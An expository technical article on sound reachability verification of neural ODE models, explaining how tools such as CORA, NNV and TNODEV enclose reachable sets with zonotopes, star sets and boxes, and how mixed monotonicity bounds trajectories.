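# Sound reachability verification of neural ODE controllers and classifiers

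## What is a neural ODE, and what does a sound verifier prove about it?

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a machine-learning model in which a neural network gives the rate at which a hidden state changes. The model solves this differential equation, and its output is the state after a set time. Engineers use neural ODEs to control physical systems, to simulate how those systems move, and as parts of image classifiers. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in a given set, usually an infinite one, leads to an acceptable output. For neural ODEs, it normally uses reachability analysis, which computes a region containing every state the model can reach from the input set and then checks that region against the requirement.

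Three tools matter most here. CORA is a MATLAB library for reachability analysis of dynamical systems in general. NNV is a neural network verifier that uses CORA's methods for nonlinear ODEs. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel introduced TNODEV, a verifier made for neural ODEs, in *TNODEV* (2026). CORA mostly represents regions as zonotopes and NNV as star sets, which are both many-sided shapes, while TNODEV uses boxes.

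### From layers to a differential equation

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, arrived at the model by way of residual networks. A residual network is a stack of layers in which each layer adds a correction to whatever it receives:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, θₜ)

Each layer of a residual network updates the hidden state h by the rule hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, θₜ), where θₜ stands for the layer's weights. This is one step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for differential equations. As the layers multiply and the steps shrink, the network approaches the differential equation dh/dt = f(h, t, θ), which defines a neural ODE. "Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" reports that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the ODE version misclassified 0.42% of the test images, against 0.41% for the residual network.

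Work on verification usually drops the explicit dependence on time and writes

dx/dt = f(x), x(0) = u

where u is the input and f is a trained network with fixed weights. A small example is the spiral benchmark, f(x) = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, with two state variables and ten hidden neurons. Evaluating f once gives only a velocity. To get the model's output one has to solve an initial value problem, that is, start at u and follow the velocities until the final time T. The flow map Φ(t, u) is the function that sends a start u to the state at time t, so the output is Φ(T, u).

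A solution exists and is unique as long as f is Lipschitz, meaning the change in its output never exceeds a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Chen and colleagues point out that finite weights and activations such as tanh or ReLU are enough to guarantee this. Uniqueness means that two different trajectories can never merge, so the flow map is invertible. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) uses the stronger fact that the flow map and its inverse are both continuous, so the boundary of the input set maps onto the boundary of the output set. As a result, a neural ODE with a single state variable can never swap the order of two inputs.

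A neural ODE has no layers for a verifier to go through. Verifiers usually push a set of inputs through an ordinary network one layer at a time, but in a neural ODE a numerical solver determines where and how often to evaluate f. Chen and colleagues found that the number of evaluations grew during training, and they considered it unclear what "depth" should mean for such a model. One could freeze the solver's steps and verify the resulting very deep network, but the proof would not necessarily hold for the equation. *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) therefore treats the residual network and the neural ODE as two related models, and uses a bound on the error between them to carry a proof about one over to the other.

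### Pure neural ODEs, GNODEs and closed loops

In a pure neural ODE, the differential equation is the whole model, as in the spiral. The flow map moves points within one space, so the input and output have the same number of coordinates. A pure neural ODE therefore can't be an image classifier that takes 784 pixels and returns ten scores.

In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022), Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues defined the general neural ODE, or GNODE, to cover such cases. A GNODE is any sequence of layers that includes at least one neural ODE; the others can be convolutional, fully connected or of other types. A GNODE with only one layer is a pure neural ODE. Their smaller convolutional classifier for MNIST applies two convolutions to the image, flattens the result into 676 numbers, evolves them under a linear ODE, and computes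 ten scores with an ordinary layer.

The remaining class is the closed loop, in which a controller reads the state of a physical system (the "plant") and acts on it, changing the state the controller reads next. Either the controller or the plant can be the neural ODE. In the cartpole benchmark, the neural ODE is the controller, which has to keep a pole upright on a cart. Its eight hidden states are coupled to four equations for the cart and pole, giving a system of twelve variables. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, the neural ODE is the plant. Eight variables describe two cars, a learned network supplies four of the eight derivatives, and a separate feed-forward network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

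These categories overlap. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues observe that a loop like the cruise control one becomes a GNODE when it is unrolled into controller layers, then the ODE for one control period, then the controller layers again, repeated for as many periods as needed. Sayed and colleagues report their cartpole results under "pure neural ODE", although four of the twelve equations are textbook mechanics. A proof about cartpole therefore covers the controller together with those four equations.

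### Reachable sets and what "sound" means

Let X₀ be the set of inputs in question. The reachable set at the final time is

R = { Φ(T, u) : u in X₀ }

and the reachable tube is the union of the reachable sets for all times t from 0 to T. X₀ normally contains uncountably many points, so no number of simulations will cover it. If f is linear there is an exact formula for the flow, and with it for R. For a nonlinear network there is in general no such formula, and the tools settle for an over-approximation Ω, a set they can compute and which contains all of R and usually some more.

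Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call a computed set sound if it contains the output of every input in X₀, and complete if, in addition, every point in it is the output of some input in X₀. They describe their own method as sound and incomplete, meaning that it computes an over-approximation. The terms also apply to verdicts. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one always determines whether the property holds.

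*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) examines how hard it is to decide whether repeatedly applying a ReLU network only four neurons wide ever takes some point in a given box to a given target region. The problem is NP-complete if the limit on the number of steps is written in unary, and NEXP-complete, which is provably harder, if the limit is written in binary. With no limit it is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case. The same results hold for five-dimensional neural ODEs discretised in time with a particular numerical scheme. A complete method for neural ODEs therefore looks unlikely, although nobody has ruled one out for the continuous equation, for which the paper leaves the question open.

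Soundness is a stricter guarantee than some related work provides. For instance, *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Grunbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) computes regions that contain the trajectories only with a chosen level of confidence.

Soundness is also a guarantee about a method, and a program that implements the method can violate it. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) built a checker that tries to confirm each step in the intermediate results of reachability tools for polynomial differential equations. It accepted all eight certificates from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. An enclosure may still be correct when its certificate is rejected, but the rejections exposed implementation problems that Qian and Platzer used to produce plainly wrong enclosures on other examples.

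### Why an enclosure can prove safety but not danger

Let S be the set of acceptable states. R lies inside Ω, so if Ω lies inside S, R does too, and the property holds for every input in X₀. If part of Ω lies outside S, the result is inconclusive, because that part might contain states the model can reach or only states that the method's over-approximation added.

The linear version of the spiral shows this slack in practice. Sayed and colleagues took the inputs X₀ = [1.8, 2.2] × [−0.2, 0.2] and asked whether the final state always lies in S = [−2, 0.1] × [1.2, 5]. It does, but TNODEV's box for the whole of X₀ did not fit in S. The tool then split X₀ into 15 smaller boxes and computed an enclosure for each. All 15 enclosures fit in S, which proved the property.

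Proving that a neural ODE is unsafe requires finding at least one input u in X₀ whose output Φ(T, u) lies outside S. An over-approximation cannot supply such an input because it does not show which of its points are actually reachable.

### Two properties

The spiral question is an instance of safe-set inclusion where S is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. If Ω is also a box, it lies inside S exactly when each of its lower bounds is at least the matching lower bound of S and each of its upper bounds is at most the matching upper bound. Using boxes does not in itself cause false alarms in this check, because the smallest box around R fits into S exactly when R does. Any false alarm therefore comes from a computed box that is larger than the smallest one.

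Classification robustness concerns the scores, or logits, that a classifier gives to the possible classes; the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Take an image x₀ that the model classifies correctly, with true class k. The input set is

X₀ = { u : |uᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

and the safe set is

S = { x : xₖ ≥ xⱼ for every other class j }

Each condition xₖ ≥ xⱼ restricts the logits to a half-space, so for ten digits S is the intersection of nine half-spaces. In their MNIST experiments, Sayed and colleagues set ε to 0.5/255, which lets all 784 pixels change at once, each by up to half a grey level. Bournez and colleagues remark that checking robustness is a reachability question, namely whether a trajectory that starts in this box can end in the region where the decision is wrong. TNODEV's check requires that Ω contain no point where another class ties with k or beats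 it, which is slightly stricter than the definition, which allows ties. A proof of robustness covers only this image and the box around it, not other images or larger changes to this one.

When the property is defined by half-spaces, the shape of Ω can affect whether the check succeeds. Suppose there are two classes, the first is the true one, and the reachable logits form the line segment from (0, −0.1) to (1, 0.9). The first logit is ahead by 0.1 everywhere on the segment, so the model is robust. But the smallest box around the segment, [0, 1] × [−0.1, 0.9], also contains the point (0, 0.9), where the second logit is ahead by 0.9, so the check fails even with the tightest possible box. Unlike a box, a zonotope or star set can represent the fact that the two logits rise and fall together.

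### Three verdicts

TNODEV returns one of three answers. SAFE means that enclosures covering all of X₀ passed the check. FALSIFIED means that a trajectory simulated from a sample input (a corner of X₀, its centre or a random point) violates the property, and TNODEV returns that trajectory as a counterexample. UNKNOWN means that TNODEV reached neither result before it ran out of time or attempts.

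An UNKNOWN verdict means that the system "may be safe or may not be safe", as TNODEV's lead author, Abdelrahman Sayed Sayed, put it in AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026). The experiments support treating the verdict as neutral rather than as a mild warning. Sayed and colleagues ran six benchmarks with three different rules for splitting the input set, and four of the eighteen runs ended in UNKNOWN. In each of those four cases, the other two splitting rules proved the same property SAFE, so the UNKNOWN verdict reflected how the search had gone and gave no information about the model.

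### The final time and the way there

The specifications that Sayed and colleagues define concern only the state at the final time T, which is appropriate for a classifier. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that when a neural ODE replaces a number of layers, T is a constant fixed before training, typically 1, and the model passes on only the value at T. When the model describes motion, every state from 0 to T matters.

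A small example shows how much a check at T can miss. Take

dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁

which is a neural ODE whose network is a single linear layer. Every trajectory circles the origin and is back where it started after a time of 2π. Let X₀ be the box [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1], let S be the larger box [0.5, 1.5] × [−0.5, 0.5] around it, and let T = 2π. At time T the reachable set is X₀ again, which lies well inside S, so the verdict is SAFE, and it is correct as an answer to the question about time T. At time π, though, every single trajectory was close to (−1, 0), far outside S. If the two coordinates are the position of a vehicle and there is a wall at (−1, 0), then every run hits the wall and the verdict is still SAFE. A tighter enclosure would not help, because the reachable set in this example is exact.

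The tube, here a ring around the origin with an inner radius of 0.9 and an outer radius of about 1.1, does catch it. The argument about enclosures still applies. If an over-approximation of the tube lies inside S, then every trajectory is safe at every moment up to T. Qian and Platzer require this in their problem statement, with a guarantee over all initial states and all times from 0 to T. The cruise control benchmark needs the tube too, because throughout a five-second manoeuvre the distance to the car in front must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. Checking only at the end of each of the fifty control periods would leave the times in between unchecked.

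## How do CORA and NNV carry a set of states through a neural ODE?

For a nonlinear neural ODE, CORA and NNV divide the time from 0 to T into short steps and compute an enclosure for each step, starting from the enclosure of the step before. If an enclosure contains points that the model can't reach, the next step carries them forward along with the reachable ones. How fast this excess grows depends largely on the shape of the enclosures.

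### The wrapping effect

The circle equation from earlier, dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁, rotates a set of states about the origin. The box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] has an area of 4. After it turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2], with an area of 8. Turning that larger box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], with an area of 16. The true set has by then made a quarter turn and coincides with the original box, so its area is still 4. After a full turn in eight such steps, the computed area is 1,024.

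This growth is called the wrapping effect, and shorter steps make it worse. Rotating a box by a small angle θ and enclosing the result in a new axis-aligned box multiplies its width by cos θ + sin θ. Over a full turn, eight steps of 45 degrees multiply the width by 16, and a hundred steps of 3.6 degrees multiply it by about 366. As the steps shrink further, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. The exact solution is a rotation, which doesn't enlarge the set. The growth comes from discarding the set's orientation after every step. TNODEV uses boxes for speed and recovers some of the lost precision by splitting the input set, whereas CORA and NNV use shapes that can rotate.

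### Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope has a centre a and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators:

Z = { a + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 }

The box above is the zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear map x ↦ Mx turns Z into exactly the zonotope with centre Ma and generators Mgᵢ. After the 45-degree turn, the generators are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which describe the tilted square exactly, and the area stays at 4 however many steps follow. The Minkowski sum of two sets, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, is also exact for zonotopes. Its centre is the sum of the two centres, and its generators are those of both zonotopes. Bounds are also quick to compute, since the largest value of a coordinate is the centre's value plus the sum of the absolute values of that coordinate in all the generators.

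Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, but a nonlinear flow bends sets. Polynomial zonotopes can bend with them, because their coefficients can be products and powers of shared factors:

PZ = { a + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ ⋯ αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ : −1 ≤ αₖ, βⱼ ≤ 1 }

The exponents Eₖᵢ are whole numbers. The gᵢ are "dependent" generators, because several of them can share a factor αₖ, and the hⱼ are "independent" generators, as in an ordinary zonotope. For example, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients α and α², give the arc of points (α, α²). Any convex enclosure of this arc also contains (0, 1), the midpoint between its two ends, which lies one unit above the arc. CORA stores such sets in the form introduced by *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019). According to the notes on the 2020 version of CORA, sparse polynomial zonotopes replaced the more limited quadratic zonotopes.

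NNV's main shape is the star set, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as

Θ = { a + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }

with basis vectors vᵢ and a list of linear constraints on the coefficients α. A zonotope is the special case in which the constraints only require −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. An affine map x ↦ Mx + c changes a into Ma + c and each vᵢ into Mvᵢ, and leaves P and q as they were. Stars can also do something zonotopes can't: keep only the part of the set in a half-space dᵀx ≤ r. This takes one extra constraint,

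(dᵀv₁)α₁ + … + (dᵀvₘ)αₘ ≤ r − dᵀa

and the result is again a star, exactly. The price is that finding the largest value of a coordinate now means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints.

*NNV* (2020), the paper on the tool's first version, gives another reason to use stars in control loops. The plant's state and the controller's command depend on the same coefficients α, so stars preserve the relation between them. For example, suppose a state x ranges over [−1, 1] and the controller returns u = −x. Then x + u is always 0, and a star keeps it at 0, but adding the intervals for x and u gives [−2, 2].

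The table compares the shapes. Its entries for boxes and the two kinds of zonotope largely follow the overview in the CORA v2026 *Manual* by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, and its entries for stars follow from the definition of a star.

| Shape | Linear map | Sum of two sets | Cut by a half-space | Quadratic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | not exact | exact | not exact | not exact |
| Zonotope | exact | exact | not exact | not exact |
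| Polynomial zonotope | exact | exact | not exact | exact if it has no independent generators |
| Star set | exact | exact | exact | not exact |

### Linear ODEs: one affine map

If the network f has no activation functions, its layers collapse into one. With two layers,

f(x) = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Ax + b, where A = W₂W₁ and b = W₂b₁ + b₂

and the neural ODE is the linear equation dx/dt = Ax + b. The tool for solving it is the matrix exponential

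e^(At) = I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + …

whose derivative with respect to t is Ae^(At). Move Ax to the left of the equation and multiply both sides by e^(−At). The left side is then the derivative of a product:

d/dt [e^(−At) x(t)] = e^(−At) b

Integrating from 0 to T and multiplying by e^(AT) gives

x(T) = e^(AT) x(0) + ∫₀ᵀ e^(A(T−s)) b ds = Mx(0) + c

The matrix M and the vector c depend on A, b and T but not on the starting point, so the flow map of a linear neural ODE is a single affine map. For the circle equation, M is a rotation by the angle T and c is zero. For the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = 1 − x, M is e^(−T) and c is 1 − e^(−T), so the map moves every starting value towards 1.

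A star with centre a, basis vectors vᵢ and constraints Pα ≤ q therefore becomes

{ (Ma + c) + α₁Mv₁ + … + αₘMvₘ : Pα ≤ q }

Each point of the new star is the output of the point with the same α in the old one, so the new star is exactly the reachable set, apart from rounding errors. This is NNV's "direct" method. It doesn't require M, because Mvᵢ is the difference between the trajectories that start at a + vᵢ and at a, so m + 1 simulations are enough. A zonotope could be mapped just as exactly, but a set that has already gone through other layers may carry constraints, and of the two, only the star can keep them.

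To compute the tube, CORA must also cover the times between the start and end of each step. For a linear system, it computes the set at the end of the step, takes the convex hull of the start and end sets, and then enlarges the hull, because trajectories are curved and the hull only covers the straight lines between the two sets. For example, if the point (1, 0) rotates by 45 degrees about the origin, it stays on the circle of radius 1, but the straight line to its new position comes within 0.924 of the origin. At the middle of the step, the hull misses the trajectory by 0.076. Halving the step reduces this gap to 0.019, so shorter steps help here, unlike in the box example.

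### CORA's method for nonlinear ODEs

When the network uses tanh or another nonlinear activation, the flow map is no longer affine. CORA replaces f with a linear function for one short time step at a time and accounts for the difference between the two. The procedure below is slightly condensed from Althoff and colleagues.

1. Choose a point x* in the current set and replace f(x) by f(x*) + J(x − x*), where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x*.
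2. Guess a set L̄ that should contain the linearisation error, meaning the difference between f and its replacement.
3. Compute the tube of the linear system over the step, allowing the error to take any value in L̄ at any moment.
4. Use the second derivatives of f to compute a set L that contains the actual error everywhere in this tube.
5. If L does not fit inside L̄, enlarge L̄ and go back to step 3. If several enlargements fail, split the current set and treat the parts separately.
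6. If L does fit, repeat the computation with L in place of L̄, which gives a tighter result. The matrix exponential moves the zonotope, and a Minkowski sum adds the effect of the error.
7. Reduce the number of generators if it exceeds the limit, and start the next step from the new set.

Step 2 guesses the error because its size depends on where the trajectories go, which in turn depends on the error. The test L ⊆ L̄ shows that the guess is valid. Roughly, while a real trajectory is inside the tube, its error is in L and hence in L̄. The tube was built to contain all trajectories with errors in L̄, so the real trajectory cannot leave it.

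As a one-dimensional example, take dx/dt = −tanh(x) with starting values in [0.4, 0.6] and a step of 0.1. At x* = 0.5 the linear replacement is −0.462 − 0.786(x − 0.5), and the error lies between 0 and 0.385(x − 0.5)². If the first guess is L̄ = [0, 0.005], the resulting tube stays within [0.36, 0.6], so x is never more than 0.14 from x*. The error could then be as large as 0.385 × 0.14², or about 0.0075, which is more than the guess allows. With L̄ = [0, 0.01] the tube still fits in [0.36, 0.6], so the bound of 0.0075 still holds and the test succeeds. Repeating the computation with L = [0, 0.0075] gives the enclosure [0.3631, 0.5487] at time 0.1.

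This equation has an exact solution, sinh x(t) = e^(−t) sinh x(0), and the true set is [0.3636, 0.5482]. The step has added about 0.0005 at each end. Because the error bound grows with the square of the distance from x*, the step would add roughly four times as much for an input set twice as wide. An analysis can therefore fail on a wide input set even if it works well on each part of that set.

In more than one dimension, the added error also lengthens the list of generators, because an error box has one generator per coordinate and each step adds at least that many. By default, CORA shortens the list with Girard's method, which replaces the generators that matter least with a box that encloses them and keeps the rest. For example, if two of the replaced generators are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), they span a tilted square with an area of 0.08, and the upright box around it has an area of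 0.16. This is the wrapping effect again, but it only affects the small generators.

### Step size, zonotope order and adaptive tuning

Shorter steps keep the trajectories closer to the linearisation point, which reduces the error per step. They also require more steps, which increases computing time and can mean reducing generators more often, so the shortest step doesn't always give the tightest result.

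The zonotope order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions, and the user sets an upper limit for it. A higher limit postpones the reductions but uses more time and memory. NNV's *Neural ODEs* tutorial loosely describes this limit as the maximum number of generators, but by CORA's definition, the limit of 20 in the tutorial's five-variable example allows 100 generators. The example covers ten seconds in steps of 0.05. If each of the 200 steps added five generators and CORA never reduced them, the order would exceed 200.

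A third setting is the number of terms kept in the series for the matrix exponential; the tutorial suggests four to six. Users can also replace the linearisation with a quadratic approximation of f, so that only third-order terms count as error. Althoff and colleagues recommend this for strongly nonlinear systems, together with polynomial zonotopes, because an ordinary zonotope can only over-approximate the result of a quadratic map. They also warn that badly chosen settings can produce an unacceptably large enclosure where better ones would give a reasonable result.

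CORA has adaptive versions of both the linear and the quadratic method, which adjust these settings during the computation and ignore the user's values. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly comparison of reachability tools, gives examples of both manual and adaptive tuning. For a ten-dimensional model of a car following a planned path, the CORA team fixed the step at 0.005 and the order at 20, and the proof succeeded. For a chemical reaction with very fast and very slow components, the team used adaptive tuning, and CORA took between 16,501 and 25,960 steps to cover 40 units of time, depending on the reaction rates. The team still set one precision parameter by hand for each variant of the reaction.

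Neither approach worked on a benchmark with two coupled oscillators whose coupling strength could be anything from 1 to 3. CORA ran into numerical problems and did not finish in a reasonable time. These systems are not neural ODEs, but CORA uses the same algorithms for neural ODEs.

### Taylor models: Flow* and JuliaReach

Flow* and JuliaReach, two other reachability tools, use Taylor models to describe the flow map itself rather than a sequence of shapes. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time and the initial state, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Because the initial state remains a variable, the enclosure can turn and bend with the flow, and wrapping mainly affects the interval.

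According to Geretti and colleagues, JuliaReach builds a Taylor model by first computing a polynomial solution without any guarantee, and it uses the last two coefficients to choose a time step. It then proposes an interval for the remainder and tests it with a Picard iteration, which inserts the candidate solution into x(0) + ∫ f(x(s)) ds. If the result fits inside the candidate, the interval is valid. If it doesn't, JuliaReach enlarges the interval or shortens the step and tries again, much as CORA enlarges L̄. In the neural ODE experiments of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the polynomials were only first-order in the initial state, so the set at any fixed time is an affine image of the initial box plus an interval, which is a zonotope.

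Flow* was harder to apply than the other tools because it required a separate written-out equation for every state variable, while they accepted f in matrix form. It also timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE in those experiments. Geretti and colleagues call JuliaReach's approach numerically sound because it uses rigorous interval bounds. Their description applies only to the method, and Qian and Platzer's checker rejected the program's certificates.

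### NNV: a different method for each layer

CORA's method for ODEs covers only the differential equation in a GNODE, not its ordinary layers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore built NNVODE, an extension of NNV that processes the model layer by layer. It computes each layer's output set with a method for that layer type, then passes the set to the next layer. For a neural ODE block, it also looks up the integration time and whether the application needs the set at the final time or the whole tube.

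Ordinary layers work on star sets, or on ImageStars, which are stars whose centre and basis vectors are images. Convolutions, batch normalisation and the weights of fully connected layers are affine maps, so they cause no loss. The activation functions are the difficult part. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so when a neuron's input can have either sign, the exact method cuts the star in two at zero and treats the halves separately. With k such neurons there may be 2ᵏ stars at the end. The approximate method, approx-star, keeps a single star. If the input x of the neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it introduces a new coefficient y for the output, with the constraints

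y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. For l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at an input of 0, where ReLU outputs exactly 0. NNVODE offers only the approximate method for tanh and sigmoid, which are curved everywhere.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used stars for these layers because earlier work had found them tighter and more efficient than zonotopes. Newer results support the claim about tightness more clearly than the claim about efficiency. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) compared tools on ordinary tanh networks. CORA's zonotopes gave output intervals 10.0% to 36.4% wider than the paper's own method did, but CORA needed the least computing time of all the tools, including NNV.

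NNVODE applies the direct method to linear ODE blocks and calls CORA, with zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, for nonlinear ones. The star set must therefore be converted before the CORA call and the result converted back to a star afterwards. Converting a zonotope to a star is exact, because the bounds −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 are already linear constraints. The reverse conversion generally loses precision, because a zonotope cannot represent the constraints that ReLU layers have added. A nonlinear ODE block in the middle of a network can therefore widen the set twice, through the conversion before it and through its own linearisation errors.

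Each of the six MNIST classifiers that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified contains a single linear ODE block. Since the integration time is fixed, the block amounts to one more affine layer x ↦ Mx + c, and any looseness in the final enclosure comes from the layers around it. Verifying these classifiers is therefore hardly different from verifying ordinary networks, and success with them is not evidence that the tool can handle a nonlinear block of similar size.

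### The damped-oscillator test of 2022

To choose among CORA's methods for nonlinear blocks, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested four of them on a model of a damped oscillator. The methods used either zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, each with fixed or adaptive settings. The model has an ODE block between two ordinary layers, and they tested it with zero, one and two augmented dimensions. These are extra state variables that let trajectories pass around each other, which they can't do in the original space because the ODE's solutions are unique. The time limit was two hours, and the table gives computing times in seconds.

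| Added dimensions | Zonotope, fixed | Zonotope, adaptive | Polynomial zonotope, fixed | Polynomial zonotope, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
| 1 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 2 | 441.0 | timed out | timed out | timed out |

Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets whenever the computation finished, but the four results were so close that their differences were visible only in magnified plots. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore used fixed-step zonotopes for the nonlinear blocks in all their later experiments.

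That choice may not carry over to other models. The paper presents the test as a comparison of methods for nonlinear ODEs, but it lists the oscillator's ODE block as three fully connected layers with no activation function listed. It uses the same notation for the linear version of the spiral, whereas the nonlinear version has an explicit tanh. If the list is right, the oscillator's block was linear, so the more elaborate methods had no linearisation error to reduce and near-identical sets are to be expected. The computing times also depend on the version of CORA and the computer used at the time. The effect of extra state variables on computing time looks robust. In a second experiment, on random models with two tanh ODE blocks each, adding states to the blocks raised the computing time far more than adding inputs or outputs to the model.

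### What current releases offer

The main NNV tool has supported neural ODEs since NNV 2.0, and the 2026 version, NNV3, still does. Most of the additions to NNV3 that Tumlin and colleagues describe are for other purposes, such as graph networks, video, fairness and errors in a network's weights. However, the new probabilistic mode could mislead a user with a neural ODE, because it draws samples instead of propagating sets and its results hold only with a stated probability. This mode is available for any feature that the sound mode supports. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NNV's developers still list neural ODEs among the models the tool can handle.

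NNV also still uses CORA for the same tasks. In NNV's current documentation, the user writes the right-hand side f as a MATLAB function, wraps it in an object that passes it to CORA, and inserts that object into a network as an "ODEblockLayer". CORA comes with NNV, and the user sets its step size, zonotope order and number of Taylor terms through NNV. The documentation names three methods, "direct" for linear ODEs, "krylov" for linear ODEs with very many variables, and "ode45" for nonlinear ones. MATLAB's standard solver is also called "ode45", but it approximates a single trajectory without any guarantee. The documentation attributes the sound enclosure to CORA.

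CORA has no layer type for neural ODEs. Its web page on neural networks covers two uses, checking a network's outputs and checking a network that controls a separate system, and a neural ODE is neither. A user can enter the neural ODE as an ordinary nonlinear system, with the network written out as the function f. For a GNODE, the user also has to connect the ODE to the other layers manually.

The CORA (2025) release notes for v2026, dated 14 October 2025, list nothing specific to neural ODEs, but one general change is useful for them. CORA's function for checking whether one set lies inside another used to return "false" both when the set was not fully inside and when the check was inconclusive. It now also returns a certificate that distinguishes these cases.

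## How can one simulation bound every trajectory?

TNODEV follows only two points through time, the lower and upper corners of a box, whereas CORA and NNV propagate a whole set of states. In most neural ODEs, the ordinary trajectories of the two corners don't bound every trajectory that starts in the box, so TNODEV moves the corners using a modified pair of equations whose solutions do. This technique, called continuous-time mixed monotonicity, requires one simulation of a system with twice as many variables as the original.

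### Systems where two corners are enough

In some systems, raising one variable never slows the rise of another. Two rooms that exchange heat through a wall behave this way:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁, dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The warmer the second room is, the faster the first one heats up, and vice versa. This means the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, has no negative entries off the diagonal. Such a system is usually called cooperative, or monotone.

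Cooperative systems preserve order. If one trajectory x starts at or below another trajectory y in every coordinate, it stays there. To see why, suppose the order is about to break in coordinate i. At that moment xᵢ = yᵢ, while every other coordinate of x is still at most the matching coordinate of y. Since fᵢ doesn't decrease in the other coordinates, fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y), so xᵢ can't overtake yᵢ. (A full proof also has to deal with ties, for which it uses the Lipschitz property of f.)

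Two simulations are therefore enough to bound every trajectory. If the first room starts at 18 to 20 degrees and the second at 21 to 23, the trajectory from the lower corner (18, 21) settles at 19.5 degrees in both rooms, and the one from the upper corner (20, 23) settles at 21.5. All other trajectories settle between these values. No smaller box contains all the final temperatures, because both corners belong to the input set.

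Neural ODEs are rarely cooperative, since trained weights have both signs. In *A Müller approach for reachability*, Jaulin (2026) traces a method for handling non-cooperative systems to a theorem Müller published in 1927. The theorem covered much more general systems, but without interval computation people could only use it on cooperative ones.

### Doubling the system

Mixed monotonicity separates the influences that push a variable up from those that push it down. It does so with a decomposition function g(x, y), which takes two states where f takes one and meets three conditions:

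- g(x, x) = f(x) for every x.
- gᵢ(x, y) never decreases when xⱼ rises, for any j other than i.
- gᵢ(x, y) never increases when any yⱼ rises.

The doubled system is

dx/dt = g(x, y), dy/dt = g(y, x)

with x starting at the lower corner of the input box and y at the upper corner. At time t, the box from x(t) to y(t) contains every state that the model can have reached.

The proof reduces this to the cooperative case. In terms of x and −y, the three conditions make all the doubled system's off-diagonal slopes non-negative, so it preserves order. In the original variables, a pair (x, y) comes before a pair (x′, y′) if x ≤ x′ and y ≥ y′. Coogan's *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems* calls this the southeast order because, when x and y are scalars, the later pair lies to the lower right on a graph.

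Now take any point p in the input box. The pair (lower corner, upper corner) comes before (p, p). Started from (p, p), the doubled system has two equal halves, and since g(x, x) = f(x) it simply runs two copies of the neural ODE, both of which are at Φ(t, p) at time t. Because the order persists,

x(t) ≤ Φ(t, p) ≤ y(t)

This holds for every p in the box, which is how a single simulation can bound infinitely many trajectories.

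### The three steps

The construction TNODEV uses comes from TIRA, a MATLAB library of methods that enclose reachable sets in boxes. Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019) give the formulas in *TIRA*.

1. **Bound the Jacobian.** Compute a box around the reachable tube, then use interval arithmetic to find numbers Lᵢⱼ and Uᵢⱼ with Lᵢⱼ ≤ Jᵢⱼ ≤ Uᵢⱼ everywhere in it.
2. **Build g.** Start from fᵢ and go through the other variables one by one. If Lᵢⱼ + Uᵢⱼ ≥ 0, the influence of variable j is mostly upward, so leave xⱼ in place and set αᵢⱼ = max(0, −Lᵢⱼ). Otherwise replace xⱼ by yⱼ and set αᵢⱼ = max(0, Uᵢⱼ). Then add αᵢⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ) for each j. Variable i itself stays as xᵢ, with no added term.
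3. **Integrate.** Solve the doubled system once, from time 0 to T.

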